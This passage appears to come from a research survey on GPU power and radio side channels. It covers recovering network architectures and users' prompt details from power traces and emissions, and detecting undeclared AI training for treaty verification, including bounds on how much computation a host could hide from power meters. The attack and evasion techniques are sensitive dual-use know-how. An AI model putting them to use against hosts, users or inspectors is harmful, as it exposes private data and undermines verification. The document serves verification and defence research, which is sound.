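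The survey *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) reports that DeepPeep, an attack on cloud GPUs, inferred the building blocks of compact networks by comparing their power draw at different batch sizes.

### Radio signals from across the room

An attacker with an antenna needs neither an account on the machine nor access to its case. In *CLAIRVOYANCE*, Liang, Zhan and colleagues (2022) recognised the layers of image networks from two metres away. They measured radiation from the clock that drives the GPU's memory. This radiation has a known frequency, about 1,700 MHz on the RTX 2080 they used, and its strength varies as the GPU reads and writes data.

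Manufacturers vary the clock's frequency to spread its emissions and avoid radio interference, which also makes the signal harder to pick out. Liang and colleagues recorded the pattern of variation on their own GPU and used it to reverse the spreading in the victim's signal. In measurements through an office wall of 16-centimetre drywall, the network's layers were barely recognisable before this correction and fairly clear after it.

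Liang and colleagues identified the layers by eye. A convolution starts with sharp spikes, forms an arc and ends with a gap, while a fully connected layer looks more even. Pooling and ReLU were too brief to see, so they inferred pooling when the next convolution was suddenly shorter. They then estimated a layer's settings from its duration. For one input size, a 3×3 convolution with 64 kernels lasted about 27,500 readings with a stride of one and 10,000 with a stride of two. Some very different settings took almost the same time, so an attacker would need several recordings to choose between them. They tested only image networks, reported no overall accuracy and described the work as preliminary.

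Xiao and colleagues later measured how distance, walls and interference affect this kind of attack, using an RTX 3060 Ti:

| Condition | Layer type correct | Layer settings correct |
|---|---|---|
| Clear line of sight | 97.1% | 88.4% |
| Behind wood | 96.0% | 87.7% |
| Behind glass | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Behind concrete | 96.1% | 85.7% |
| Wi-Fi access point one metre from the victim | 88.4% | 80.7% |
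| Wi-Fi access point two metres from the victim | 96.6% | 85.5% |
| Receiver five metres away | 86.7% | 81.7% |

Walls made little difference, but accuracy in identifying layer types dropped to 42.3% at seven metres. In a preliminary test, a dish-shaped antenna worked from more than ten metres.

Both teams recorded emissions from a single victim computer in an ordinary building, and neither tested a data-centre GPU. In a server hall, an antenna would pick up many GPUs of the same model, at most a few metres apart and emitting at nearly the same frequencies. Separating their signals would probably be much harder than filtering out one Wi-Fi access point. Both teams suggest running a second network on the victim's GPU to mask the first, although Xiao and colleagues warn that this can slow inference considerably. They also consider jamming, but the signal spreads across five to six gigahertz,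 so a jammer would disrupt Wi-Fi as well. Neither team tested a shielded room. A closed metal enclosure should block far more of the signal than drywall or concrete, but how much would escape through the gaps for cables and cooling is an open question.

The classifier also has to match the target GPU. When Xiao and colleagues trained it on one generation of consumer GPU and tested it on another, it identified layer types with an average accuracy of 70.5%. An attacker with no data-centre GPU to train it on would probably do worse.

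### Users' text can leak too

These signals can also reveal information about the text a model is processing. Some language models use a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks, called experts. DeepSeek-V2 Lite, for instance, has 64 experts in a layer and uses six of them for each token. The choice depends on the token, so the pattern of computation carries information about the text.

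*MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) observed this pattern from the same machine as the model, for example by reading the GPU's performance counters. The attacks inferred patients' private details from health-record prompts with a 99.8% success rate and reconstructed the model's replies with a 92.8% success rate.

Slow power readings also carry some of this information. Fu and colleagues read the A100's total power 50 times per second while a mixture-of-experts model in one partition processed text by synthetic authors. They estimated the authors' ages with an average error of 9.6 years, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the middle age. The improvement is small, and the attacker had to send the same public requests many times.

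Alhalawani and colleagues recovered text much more precisely, but with a probe against the board. Their classifier was 97.2% accurate on the 50 words it was trained on. For words outside that set, a second method ranked the correct token in its top 100, out of about 128,000 possible tokens, 67% of the time. A host could therefore object to detailed measurements to protect its users' privacy, even when the model's design is public.

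### Models split across many GPUs

No published experiment has tried to recover the architecture of a frontier-scale model running across many GPUs. Xiao and colleagues leave the problem to future work and suggest using several antennas to separate the GPUs' signals. *NVBleed* (2025), the nearest work on links between GPUs, used NVLink traffic to identify which application was running, not to recover a large model's architecture. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) measured models of up to 21 billion parameters on a single H200, a recent data-centre GPU, but only to distinguish training from inference and other work.

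An observer measuring one GPU sees only part of a model that is split across several. If an operator spread GPT-3's 96 layers evenly over eight GPUs, a perfect measurement of one GPU would show 12 layers. Operators can also divide each layer among several GPUs, so that one GPU's work would reflect only a fraction of the layer's width. The observer would need to know how the operator had divided the model to infer the full architecture from either measurement. Large services also combine requests from many users, so batch size and text length can vary between passes, which changes how long each pass takes.

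## What survives in a power trace from a rack or a whole building?

A meter on a rack or a building measures the combined power of every GPU behind it, so an operator can't hide part of a model from the meter by splitting the model across GPUs. But smoothing between the chips and the meter can erase the power variations from individual layers, which last milliseconds, while barely changing those from training steps, which last seconds.

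### From the chip to the grid connection

A GPU's own sensors give the power readings closest to the computation. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) recorded these readings on data-centre GPUs ten times per second in *LLM-PowerTrace*. They warn that the sensors on NVIDIA's A100 and H100 measure power for only part of the running time and may average over a window, so short spikes can shrink or vanish in the readings. The sensors also leave out the power drawn by the rest of the server. In a machine with four H100s and two CPUs, the GPUs can draw 2,800 watts and the CPUs another 720.

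Next, the capacitors in the rack's power supplies store a little energy, which covers brief changes in demand. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), by engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, reports that GPUs can exceed their rated power for about 50 milliseconds, and that designers normally keep those peaks from getting past the power supplies. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's GB300 racks have extra capacitors for changes of up to 60 milliseconds. Swings that last for seconds still get past the power supplies.

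Batteries can remove slower changes as well. Jensen and colleagues built a 10-kilowatt prototype in which a battery limits how fast the power drawn from the grid may change. With a limit of 10% of rated power per second, their control equation implies that a power swing repeating every four seconds would reach the grid at about 6% of its original size. Some operators already reduce these swings in software. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a program that gives GPUs extra work when their power dips.

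A whole building's power trace also includes cooling and lighting. *Sub-Synchronous Control Interaction Risk of Large Data Center Loads* (2026) models a data centre's load as 80% computing equipment, 15% cooling motors and 5% lighting. Cooling mostly adds a slowly changing background, which makes small variations harder to pick out. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026), a review of 160 documents on the electrical behaviour of data centres, reports that a server's power supply holds its input current steady for one or two mains cycles. A building's total power therefore takes roughly 50 milliseconds to change, even though a single GPU's power can change within microseconds.

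Meters further from the chips are not always slower. Grid operators use phasor measurement units, which typically report voltage and current 30 or 60 times per second, and recorders that capture the raw electrical waveform thousands of times per second. In *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations*, Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues (2026) found that phasor units work well for oscillations of about 0.1 to 2 Hz but can badly understate faster ones, because they filter the signal before reporting it. Waveform recorders keep the fast oscillations. Choukse and colleagues note that utilities compare planned and actual consumption over much longer intervals, of 5 to 15 minutes.

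### A 100-layer model at eight sampling rates

Suppose a model has 100 layers and each training step takes four seconds. A step runs through every layer once forwards and once backwards, which makes 200 layer passes of about 20 milliseconds each. (The backward pass needs about twice as much arithmetic, so real passes would be nearer 13 milliseconds forwards and 27 backwards. The example also ignores the time GPUs spend communicating.)

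| Instrument | Readings per second | Readings in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic sensor on a GPU's power cable | 47,000 | 940 per layer pass |
| Waveform recorder at a substation | 4,800 | 96 per layer pass |
| Phasor measurement unit | 60 | About one per layer pass |
| GPU telemetry, as Wang and colleagues read it | 10 | One per five layer passes |
| GPU telemetry, as in the Energon attack | 7 | One per seven layer passes |
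| Rack or building meter | 1 | Four per step |
| One-minute average | 1/60 | One per 15 steps |
| Five-minute average | 1/300 | One per 75 steps |

A layer pass every 20 milliseconds creates a ripple in the power at 50 Hz. If a meter averages over a period T, the share of a ripple of frequency f that survives is:

surviving share = |sin(πfT)| / (πfT), which is never more than 1/(πfT)

Averaging over one second leaves at most 1/(50π), or 0.64%, of a layer ripple near 50 Hz. A ripple at exactly 50 Hz would cancel completely, because 50 full cycles fit into the second, but real layer passes are not that regular. The training step repeats at 0.25 Hz, and 90% of its pattern survives the same average. Averaging over a minute reduces the step pattern to about 2% or less.

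The power supplies smooth the signal somewhat before it reaches the meter. If we roughly approximate their 50-millisecond limit as a 50-millisecond average, at most 13% of the 50 Hz ripple gets through. A fast recorder on the building's supply could still measure a ripple that size if nothing else reduced it.

A meter that takes instant snapshots instead of averaging can still record a fast ripple, but at a false, lower frequency, an effect called aliasing. If it takes seven snapshots per second of a 50 Hz ripple, each snapshot lands a seventh of a cycle further into the ripple's cycle than the last, so the trace shows a 1 Hz rhythm at the ripple's full size. Ripples at 43 and 57 Hz would also appear at 1 Hz, so this trace alone can't identify the true frequency. A second recording at eight snapshots per second would distinguish the three, because ripples at 43, 50 and 57 Hz would appear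 at 3, 2 and 1 Hz respectively. A low sampling rate therefore reliably protects the layer pattern only if the meter also averages.

Aliasing is a bigger risk for GPU telemetry than for building meters, because some of NVIDIA's readings are instantaneous. Wang and colleagues used an instantaneous reading for their training runs and a smoothed one for most of their inference runs. The sensor may do some averaging even for the instantaneous reading.

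Electrical equipment can also cause oscillations in power that are unrelated to the model. Cheerla describes 49 and 71 Hz components inside a Meta data centre in 2017, which came from power supplies interacting with the building's wiring. An observer looking for the example's 50 Hz ripple could easily mistake the 49 Hz component for it. In Virginia, a 14.7 Hz oscillation lasted about two hours, and the data centre's owner traced it to its backup power supplies. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) reports that disturbances once per second repeatedly set off an oscillation of about 11 Hz at a data centre in the Midwestern United States.

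### Adding up 10,000 GPUs

GPUs in a large training job all compute at nearly full power, then pause at the same time to exchange results. Jensen and colleagues report that an H100's power falls by 80% almost instantly during this pause, so 10,000 H100s rated at 700 watts each would drop from 7 megawatts to 1.4. Because the GPUs drop together, the whole 5.6-megawatt swing would appear at the building's meter.

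Patterns with random timing add up much more slowly. Suppose each GPU's power also ripples by 70 watts as it moves from layer to layer. If all 10,000 ripples lined up, they would total 700 kilowatts. If each GPU were at a random point in its cycle, most of the ripples would cancel, and the total would typically be about 70 × √10,000 watts, or 7 kilowatts. That is 1% of the aligned total and 0.1% of the cluster's 7 megawatts. Averaging over one second would cut the 7 kilowatts to 45 watts or less.

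The cancellation depends on the GPUs being out of step by a large part of a layer pass. GPUs that hold identical copies of a model start each step together, so their layer passes may stay close to alignment. If their offsets follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the share of the ripple that survives the addition is about exp(−(2πfσ)²/2), down to the 1% that remains when the timing is random:

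| Typical offset between GPUs | Share of a 50 Hz ripple that survives |
|---|---|
| 2 milliseconds | 82% |
| 5 milliseconds | 29% |
| 10 milliseconds | About 1% |

The total power trace of a tightly synchronised cluster could keep much of the layer pattern. The host would then depend on the power supplies and the meter's averaging to remove it. Putting different layers on different GPUs would spread the timing further, since the GPUs would be working on different layers at any given moment.

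An observer could also reduce random noise by lining up repeated steps and averaging them. A four-second step repeats 21,600 times a day, so averaging a full day of steps would reduce the noise by a factor of about 150. This would recover a faint layer pattern only if the pattern repeated in the same way every time. Steps that varied in length by even 10 or 20 milliseconds would blur it.

Measurements confirm that the shared power swings add up in full. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, ran training and fine-tuning jobs on up to 16 machines with four H100s each. The standard deviation of the power grew in proportion to the number of machines, whereas independent variations would have grown only with the square root of that number. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) describes the same step change appearing at the building's distribution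 units, its substation and its grid connection. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) describes training jobs spread over several campuses that make power rise and fall together at several substations.

Choukse and colleagues published a power trace from a large production training job. Most of its variation fell between 0.2 and 3 Hz, or cycles of about five seconds to a third of a second. Jensen and colleagues analyzed a trace from the same paper and found that the largest dips came about every 22 seconds.

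Checkpoints and restarts remain visible in power averaged over even longer periods. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model that lets training resume after a failure, and the GPUs may sit nearly idle while the system writes it. If the 10,000 H100s paused for ten seconds, a one-minute average would fall by about 0.9 megawatts, or 13%, and a five-minute average would fall by about 0.2 megawatts. A failure that stopped the job for ten minutes would show up clearly in both averages.

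Other jobs on the site can hide these events. Vercellino and colleagues simulated a 10-megawatt data centre running a mixture of jobs. At 60% utilisation it handled about 7,600 jobs a day, and none stood out in the total for long. A site devoted to one large training run has no other jobs to hide these events. Inference events are also partly hidden, because users' requests arrive at different times and the resulting bursts partly cancel. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) reports that training creates repeated power fluctuations across a whole facility, while inference does not create similar patterns.

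### A year of readings from a real data centre

Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*, studied a 100-megawatt data centre served by Dominion Energy, which employs several of them. They first investigated swings of 10 to 15 megawatts on a nearby power line. Operators had noticed the swings after another line failed and suspected that the grid was becoming unstable. Recordings showed that the data centre's load had been swinging at the same rate before the failure, about 0.4 Hz, or one cycle every 2.5 seconds.

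The raw recordings had 4,800 readings per second, but 30 per second were enough to find the source, and even coarser data were enough to cover the full year. The rhythm changed several times over that year, and each pattern lasted at least several days. A 0.7 Hz cycle dominated in the first summer and never returned. The most common cycle was 0.2 Hz, and the 0.4 Hz cycle appeared nearly a year after the site opened.

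These cycles are the right length to be training steps, but Mishra and colleagues did not identify the workload. If they were training steps, a change from 0.7 to 0.2 Hz would mean the steps became more than three times as long. The operator could have started training a larger model, used more data per step, or moved the job to fewer GPUs. Measurements at the grid connection can't show which of these happened. Cheerla similarly notes that a sudden drop in load can look identical from the grid whether the computing paused or the site switched to backup power.

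### Why a step's energy does not give the model's size

An observer who can separate one training step from the next can estimate its energy by multiplying the average power by the step's length. Wang and colleagues found that this energy closely follows the amount of arithmetic. For one fine-tuning method on H200 GPUs, a straight line explained 99.2% of the variation:

energy per step ≈ 2,176 joules + 4.52 joules × (trillions of operations)

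The arithmetic in a training step is roughly:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The factor of six is the sum of about two operations per parameter in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. For each token, the forward pass needs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The backward pass needs twice as many operations because it calculates how the error depends on each layer's inputs as well as on its weights.

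The formula gives only the product of parameters and tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters that processes 4 million tokens per step needs 1.68 × 10¹⁸ operations, and so does a model with 140 billion parameters that processes 2 million. If they run on the same hardware with the same efficiency, their steps take the same time and use the same energy. An observer needs something else to separate them:

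| | 70 billion parameters | 140 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per step | 4 million | 2 million |
| Operations per step | 1.68 × 10¹⁸ | 1.68 × 10¹⁸ |
| Data in one set of gradients, at 2 bytes per parameter | 140 gigabytes | 280 gigabytes |
| Size of a checkpoint, at 12 bytes per parameter | 840 gigabytes | 1,680 gigabytes |
| Length of the run, at 20 tokens per parameter and 4 seconds per step | 16 days | 65 days |

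Gradients are the corrections that GPUs exchange at the end of each step. The checkpoint figure includes the weights and the two extra numbers per parameter that common training methods keep, at four bytes each.

If the host disclosed its batch settings, an observer could immediately tell the two models apart, but the power trace may also contain clues. If the site writes checkpoints at 100 gigabytes per second and training stops in the meantime, the pause would last 8.4 seconds for the smaller model and 16.8 for the larger one. One meter reading per second would be enough to distinguish them. The observer would need to know the storage speed, and the method would fail if the GPUs kept working while the system wrote the checkpoint. The time spent exchanging gradients is a weaker clue because software can overlap communication with computation, as Choukse and colleagues note.

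The length of a training run is a clue to the model's size only if the developer followed a known recipe. Twenty tokens per parameter is a rule of thumb from 2022, and a developer who trains for longer than it suggests would make a small model look like a larger one.

An observer who knows the product of parameters and tokens still doesn't know much of the design. In a mixture-of-experts model, the energy depends only on the parameters that each token uses. One of the Qwen3 models that Wang and colleagues tested has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion per token. Long sequences also add work in the attention layers. By Wang and colleagues' formula, a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers, an embedding dimension of 8,192 and sequences of 8,192 tokens would need about 15% more operations than the simple formula predicts. That extra work depends on the number of layers, but the observer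 would have to know the sequence length and embedding dimension to infer the number of layers from it.

The average power level is even less informative. Wang and colleagues found that during inference, larger models, more simultaneous requests and longer texts all raise a GPU's power along the same curve towards its limit, so many combinations of the three could produce the same reading. Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal (2026) found in *From Servers to Sites* that a server's power closely followed the number of requests it was handling, so over time an observer would learn more about traffic than about the model.

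### Data for testing these limits

Two collections from 2026 would let researchers test some of these calculations. LLM-PowerTrace, from October, covers 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 inference runs on models with 0.27 billion to 235 billion parameters. It includes readings every 100 milliseconds and each run's full settings. Wang and colleagues have put an explorer and their code online, and promise to release the complete dataset once the paper is accepted.

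Even at ten readings per second, a fine-tuning trace from a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model shows the forward and backward passes, the number of small batches in each step and the pauses for checkpoints. Individual layers run too briefly to appear. A host might want to keep these training settings secret even if its architecture stayed hidden.

Wang and colleagues tested their energy formulas by leaving out one model size, batch size or sequence length at a time, and the predictions were close. An attacker has to solve the reverse problem, inferring these settings from a power trace. Researchers could use the dataset to try this on models missing from the training data, a test that Energon did not include. They could also average the traces over longer periods, or add many together with different offsets, to find the point where the attack stops working.

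The dataset has no runs on more than one machine and no readings from server or building meters. Vercellino and colleagues' April collection partly fills the first gap, with readings every 0.1 seconds from jobs on up to 16 machines. It has only two training workloads, a language model and an image generator, so it is more useful for studying how power adds up across machines than for telling architectures apart. The paper's facility profiles come from a simulation with one-minute steps, and no one compared them with a real building's meter.

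No published study appears to have recovered a network's architecture from a rack or building meter. The averaging calculations suggest one reason, at least for slow meters. But the lack of successful attacks is weak evidence that they are impossible, because few researchers have had the recordings to try. At a session of NASPI (2026), a North American forum on grid measurement, one attendee described data-centre waveforms as "very hard to come by", with very few public ones from actual facilities. Grid engineers who have recordings study them for signs of instability and have little reason to work out the model's architecture.

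The absence of an attack is also weak evidence that fast recorders can't reveal a model's architecture. A waveform recorder on a tightly synchronised cluster would avoid slow averaging and random timing, the two protections that matter most in the calculations. Researchers could test this by training several known models on one cluster, recording the building's electrical supply at full speed, and checking whether anyone could match the recordings to the models.

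## Can a power trace show training without showing the architecture?

Most proposed rules for AI agreements depend on whether a site trains models or only serves finished ones, and on how much computing a training run used. An inspector could check both without knowing how many layers a model has. But the readings used to check them may also help someone work out the model's design.

### What agreements would ask of power data

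*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), sets out six largely independent ways for states to check each other's large AI projects, meaning those that use thousands of AI chips for months. One of the six relies on sensors outside the chips, such as power meters. The host state declares its work, and the inspector re-runs parts of it on trusted machines. The inspector then uses the power readings to check whether the declared work accounts for all the computing the chips did. A sensor on every chip would give the most precise total but could require millions of devices. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

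Baker and colleagues also consider using power only to label work as training or inference. They treat this as a supplement because the label is too coarse to check compliance with a rule against one kind of training. It would be more useful if a rule banned all training at a site.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) compares eight sets of proposals. Four include off-chip checks at declared sites, and five include power monitoring to find hidden sites from electricity records. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts around the clock, but so do some cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills. Power data is therefore more useful at a site that inspectors already know about.

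Four of the eight proposals would prohibit training runs above a fixed number of operations, with limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. The proposal with the lowest limit would also monitor runs above 10²².

In the other 2025 report that shaped this research, Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) catalogued ways to verify an agreement. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) draws two methods from it. In the first, the inspector trains a classifier on labelled examples of training and other work, which can be done without seeing the host's model, then applies it to the host's chips. In the second, called a signature check, the inspector records the host's model doing its permitted work on the host's own chips and later flags anything that looks different.

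### Detecting training with a GPU's own counters

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier that reads nine NVML counters once per second: GPU utilisation, memory utilisation, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic in each direction between the GPU and the CPU. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200 data-centre GPU. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering.

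The researchers cut the recordings into 30-second windows and summarised each one with features such as its average power and how regularly its power pattern repeated. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, then classified each window as training or not. It classified 98.2% of windows correctly, identifying 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagging 3.06% of the others.

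The method also worked on unfamiliar hardware. When Rahman and Tajdari left one GPU model out of the training data, the classifier was still more than 99% accurate on that model's ordinary workloads, but the accuracy of Maia and colleagues' layer classifier fell to 61% on the least familiar card. Training detection seems to rely on features that many chips share, so an inspector could develop a classifier elsewhere and bring it to the site. The classifier's training data would need to include a mixture of GPUs, though, because classifiers trained on a single consumer card often scored below 50% on data-centre GPUs.

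An error rate of 3.06% still means many false alarms at a large site. Among 10,000 GPUs that are not training, the classifier would flag about 306 in any 30-second window. The table shows what happens when some of the 10,000 are training:

| GPUs training | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 306 | 0% |
| 100 | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 989 | 275 | 78% |
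| 5,000 | 4,945 | 153 | 97% |

A single flag is weak evidence at a site where little training happens. The total number of flags is more useful, because a run on 1,000 GPUs would raise it from about 306 to 1,264. But an inspector can rely on that comparison only if the host's ordinary work resembles the work in the tests. A site that served one unusual model might produce false flags on nearly every GPU.

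Waiting for repeated flags might reduce these errors. If errors in successive windows were independent, the chance of three in a row would be 0.0306³, or about 0.3 in 10,000 GPUs. They are probably not independent, because a job that looks like training in one window is likely to look like it in the next. The 3.06% figure is a share of windows, so it doesn't show how many different jobs caused the errors.

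Detection also becomes less reliable when an operator deliberately disguises training, and it fell to 43% in Rahman and Tajdari's hardest case.

The host's software reports the counter readings, so a dishonest host could falsify them. Rahman and Tajdari accept that their method needs new hardware protections before an inspector could trust it. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Saleh K. (2026) tries to avoid the counters by timing test computations, whose speed changes when the GPU is busy with other work. The inspector could also use their own sensor.

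### Detecting training from outside the chip

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of an H200 GPU. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was the weight update, which draws less power than the forward and backward passes before it, probably because it spends much of its time waiting for memory.

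The probe responds only to changes faster than 34 Hz, so it does not register the average current. The classifier also did not use signal strength. An inspector can therefore detect training without learning a GPU's average power, one of the readings that might distinguish a large model from a small one.

Some evidence suggests that language models have similar power patterns during training. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a 2026 workshop study, fitted a verifier to power readings from training Llama models on a single GPU, then measured how far other workloads were from that reference. Training runs of Qwen, a separate family of language models, were close to it. Inference and the training of ResNet-50, an image network, were further away. BERT, an older kind of transformer, was near the verifier's boundary.

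An inspector would welcome the match between Llama and Qwen. But the same distance score differed between ResNet-50 and BERT training, so it contains some information about the architecture. A host might accept a yes-or-no answer from this verifier but object to sharing the score.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied detection with a meter on the supply to a whole site. They had no measurements from such a meter, so they generated power traces from a mathematical model. In the model, training runs alternate between high-power computation and low-power communication 0.5 to 1.5 times per second, inference power fluctuates irregularly, and several small jobs run in the background.

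The detector looks for a steady rhythm in five minutes of power readings. Real training steps speed up and slow down, so the detector has to follow a rhythm that drifts. It splits the readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measures the strength of each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. It then finds the path from frame to frame with the highest score:

score = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − λ Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

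N is the number of frames, and kⱼ is the frequency the path takes in frame j. L is the natural logarithm of the ratio of that frequency's strength to the frame's median strength. The penalty λ is 1 for each 0.0625 Hz the path moves between frames, which lets the path drift but keeps it from jumping between random peaks. The alarm threshold was about 0.91. A perfectly steady rhythm would reach it at about 2.5 times the median strength, since e^0.91 is about 2.5.

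The detector caught at least 96% of ordinary training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window. At that rate, a site that never trained would set off about three alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from successive windows, which produced three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days.

The meter had to take at least two readings per second and average over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 33% with one reading per second and to 32% with a one-second average, which cancels a rhythm near 1 Hz.

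These limits assume that training steps last about a second. The most common rhythm at the Virginia data centre that Mishra and colleagues studied was 0.2 Hz, or one cycle every five seconds, and the largest dips in Choukse and colleagues' production trace came about every 22 seconds. If training caused the Virginia rhythm, it would have been outside the detector's search range, though the detector might still have picked up a faster overtone. Kimpson and colleagues note that an inspector could search lower frequencies by using longer frames. A slower meter could also detect slower steps, since following a five-second cycle takes only a little more than 0.4 readings per second.

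The detector finds regular cycles, but training isn't the only source of them. Large batches of inference can produce similar cycles, and Kimpson and colleagues measured one of 0.31 to 0.45 Hz on an A100 that came from the card's own power control. An alarm would therefore be a reason to ask the host for an explanation.

Like the probe on the H200, this detector discards average power. It keeps the length of the training step, which depends on the model, the batch size and the hardware. Many combinations of these give the same length, so the host would reveal much less than it would with a trace of individual layers.

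### Counting operations

An inspector can check a limit on total operations without knowing the model's size. In the earlier example, a power meter could not tell the steps of a 70-billion-parameter model from those of a 140-billion-parameter one, because each step took 1.68 × 10¹⁸ operations in both. The inspector can multiply that number by the number of steps to get the total. The smaller model's 350,000 steps add up to 5.9 × 10²³ operations, under a limit of 10²⁴, and the larger model's 1.4 million steps add up to 2.4 × 10²⁴, over the limit.

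The inspector still has to estimate the number of operations from the energy used. This works well when the settings are known, as Wang and colleagues' energy formula showed, but much less well when a host is trying to hide computation.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculated how much computation a host could hide from a perfect power meter in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). They measured the energy per operation on an NVIDIA A100, where it varies with the number format and the values being multiplied.

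Suppose the host declares work that fills 42% of the A100's capacity for 16-bit arithmetic, or 131 trillion operations per second. In the experiments, each operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), so the declared work could draw 144 to 287 watts. The GPU's idle power was uncertain by another 41 watts. If the host does the declared work at the lowest energy per operation, it could use about 184 watts for undeclared work without exceeding the power that the declared work alone might draw.

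Hidden 8-bit operations can use as little as 0.51 picojoules each, so 184 watts is enough for about 361 trillion per second, or 1.16 times the GPU's entire 16-bit capacity. The hidden work would also fit on the chip, because the GPU is free 58% of the time and runs 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic.

This is an upper bound, since it assumes that every uncertainty favours the host at once. If the hidden work also has to use 16-bit numbers, the bound falls to 0.66. The researchers constructed a schedule to match the expected energy, and it hid at least 0.41. The strictest set of restrictions on the host lowers the bound to 0.059, but it includes letting the inspector re-run the declared work, which needs the model and its code. A precise count therefore requires the host to share far more than a power trace, unless the re-run happens somewhere the inspector can't look inside.

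*flop around and find out llm training workload size* tries to estimate the number of training operations from side-channel readings of GPUs, so that developers would not have to share code or data. It notes that laws with operation thresholds, such as California's SB 53, rely on companies' own reports, which an international agreement could not accept without verification.

### Is the telemetry privacy-preserving?

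Rahman and Tajdari call their nine counters privacy-preserving. The counters record physical effects such as power and temperature, and do not directly expose the weights, the training data or hyperparameters (settings such as the number of layers or the batch size). An observer may still be able to infer some of those settings from the readings. The experiments tested how well the counters reveal training, but not how well they reveal a model's design.

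Energon picked a model's design from a short list using only two of those counters, power and temperature, read seven times per second. Rahman and Tajdari's monitor reads seven more counters, but less often.

Energon would probably still have worked with one reading per second, because its models differed in average power and in how quickly they warmed the GPU, and both change slowly. If individual readings scatter by 10 watts around a model's average, Energon's 840 readings in two minutes would give that average to within about 0.3 watts, and 120 readings would give it to within about 0.9 watts. Two models that differed by 5 watts would be easy to tell apart at either rate. This is an inference, because no one appears to have repeated the attack at the slower rate.

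Other researchers had already used telemetry to tell models apart. In the MIT Supercloud challenge, Tang and colleagues (2022) asked entrants to identify model types from a university computing cluster's monitoring data. Rahman and Tajdari cite WAVE, which distinguishes families of inference work with 87 to 93% accuracy. WAVE uses much more detailed counters, which make the work take at least 13 times as long, so a host would be unlikely to leave them on.

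Memory in use may be the most revealing of the nine counters. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, so the total memory in use across a group of GPUs sets an upper limit on the size of the model they hold. Inference software often reserves nearly all the memory in advance, which would hide how much it actually uses. Training also stores gradients and other data, so the model would be smaller than the limit. An agreement could leave this counter out, but Rahman and Tajdari added features based on how memory fills up to catch their hardest cases, so leaving it out might weaken detection.

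Large training runs may well reveal less about their architecture than Energon's models did. Developers pay for every hour of GPU time, so they try to keep the chips busy, and busy chips draw close to their maximum power whatever the architecture. Kimpson and colleagues found that an A100 training at full load drew about 370 watts, and that the rhythm of the training steps changed this by only a few watts. If every large model holds its GPUs near the same level, their temperature would also settle, and average power would reveal little about which model is running.

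Energon's conditions were more favourable to the attacker, because its GPU started each recording cool and some of its small models may have left the GPU partly idle. Slow telemetry is therefore probably a greater privacy risk for small inference jobs than for large training runs. Large runs could still differ in average power, because GPUs pause to communicate, and the length of the pauses depends on the model and how the operator has divided it among them.

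The signature check raises a bigger concern, but it detects training well. Kimpson recorded permitted work on an H200 and fitted a model to those recordings alone. The model then detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. It wrongly flagged 0.6% of windows while the GPU was generating text and 0.1% while it was idle.

But the recordings were taken from the GPU's power cables at about 200,000 readings per second. Maia and colleagues recovered whole image networks with a sensor in the same place at 47,000 readings per second. An inspector who kept recordings of the host's own model might be able to do the same, although nobody has tried this on an H200 with a language model. One recording session would not be enough, because a reference made from a few minutes of one run flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. The host would have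 to allow repeated recordings of every kind of work it declared.

### One dataset for both questions

Researchers have measured training detection and architecture recovery on different chips, with different models and at different sampling rates:

| Readings per second | Source of the readings | Training detection | Architecture recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38,000 to 9.8 million | One GPU's power cables | 92 to 97% accuracy (Gargiulo and Kulp) | 40 of 64 image networks exactly right at 47,000 (Maia and colleagues) |
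| 20 | Simulated site meter | At least 96% of runs (Kimpson and colleagues) | Not tested |
| 7 | GPU's own sensors | Not tested in this study | At least 96% accuracy, choosing from a list (Energon) |
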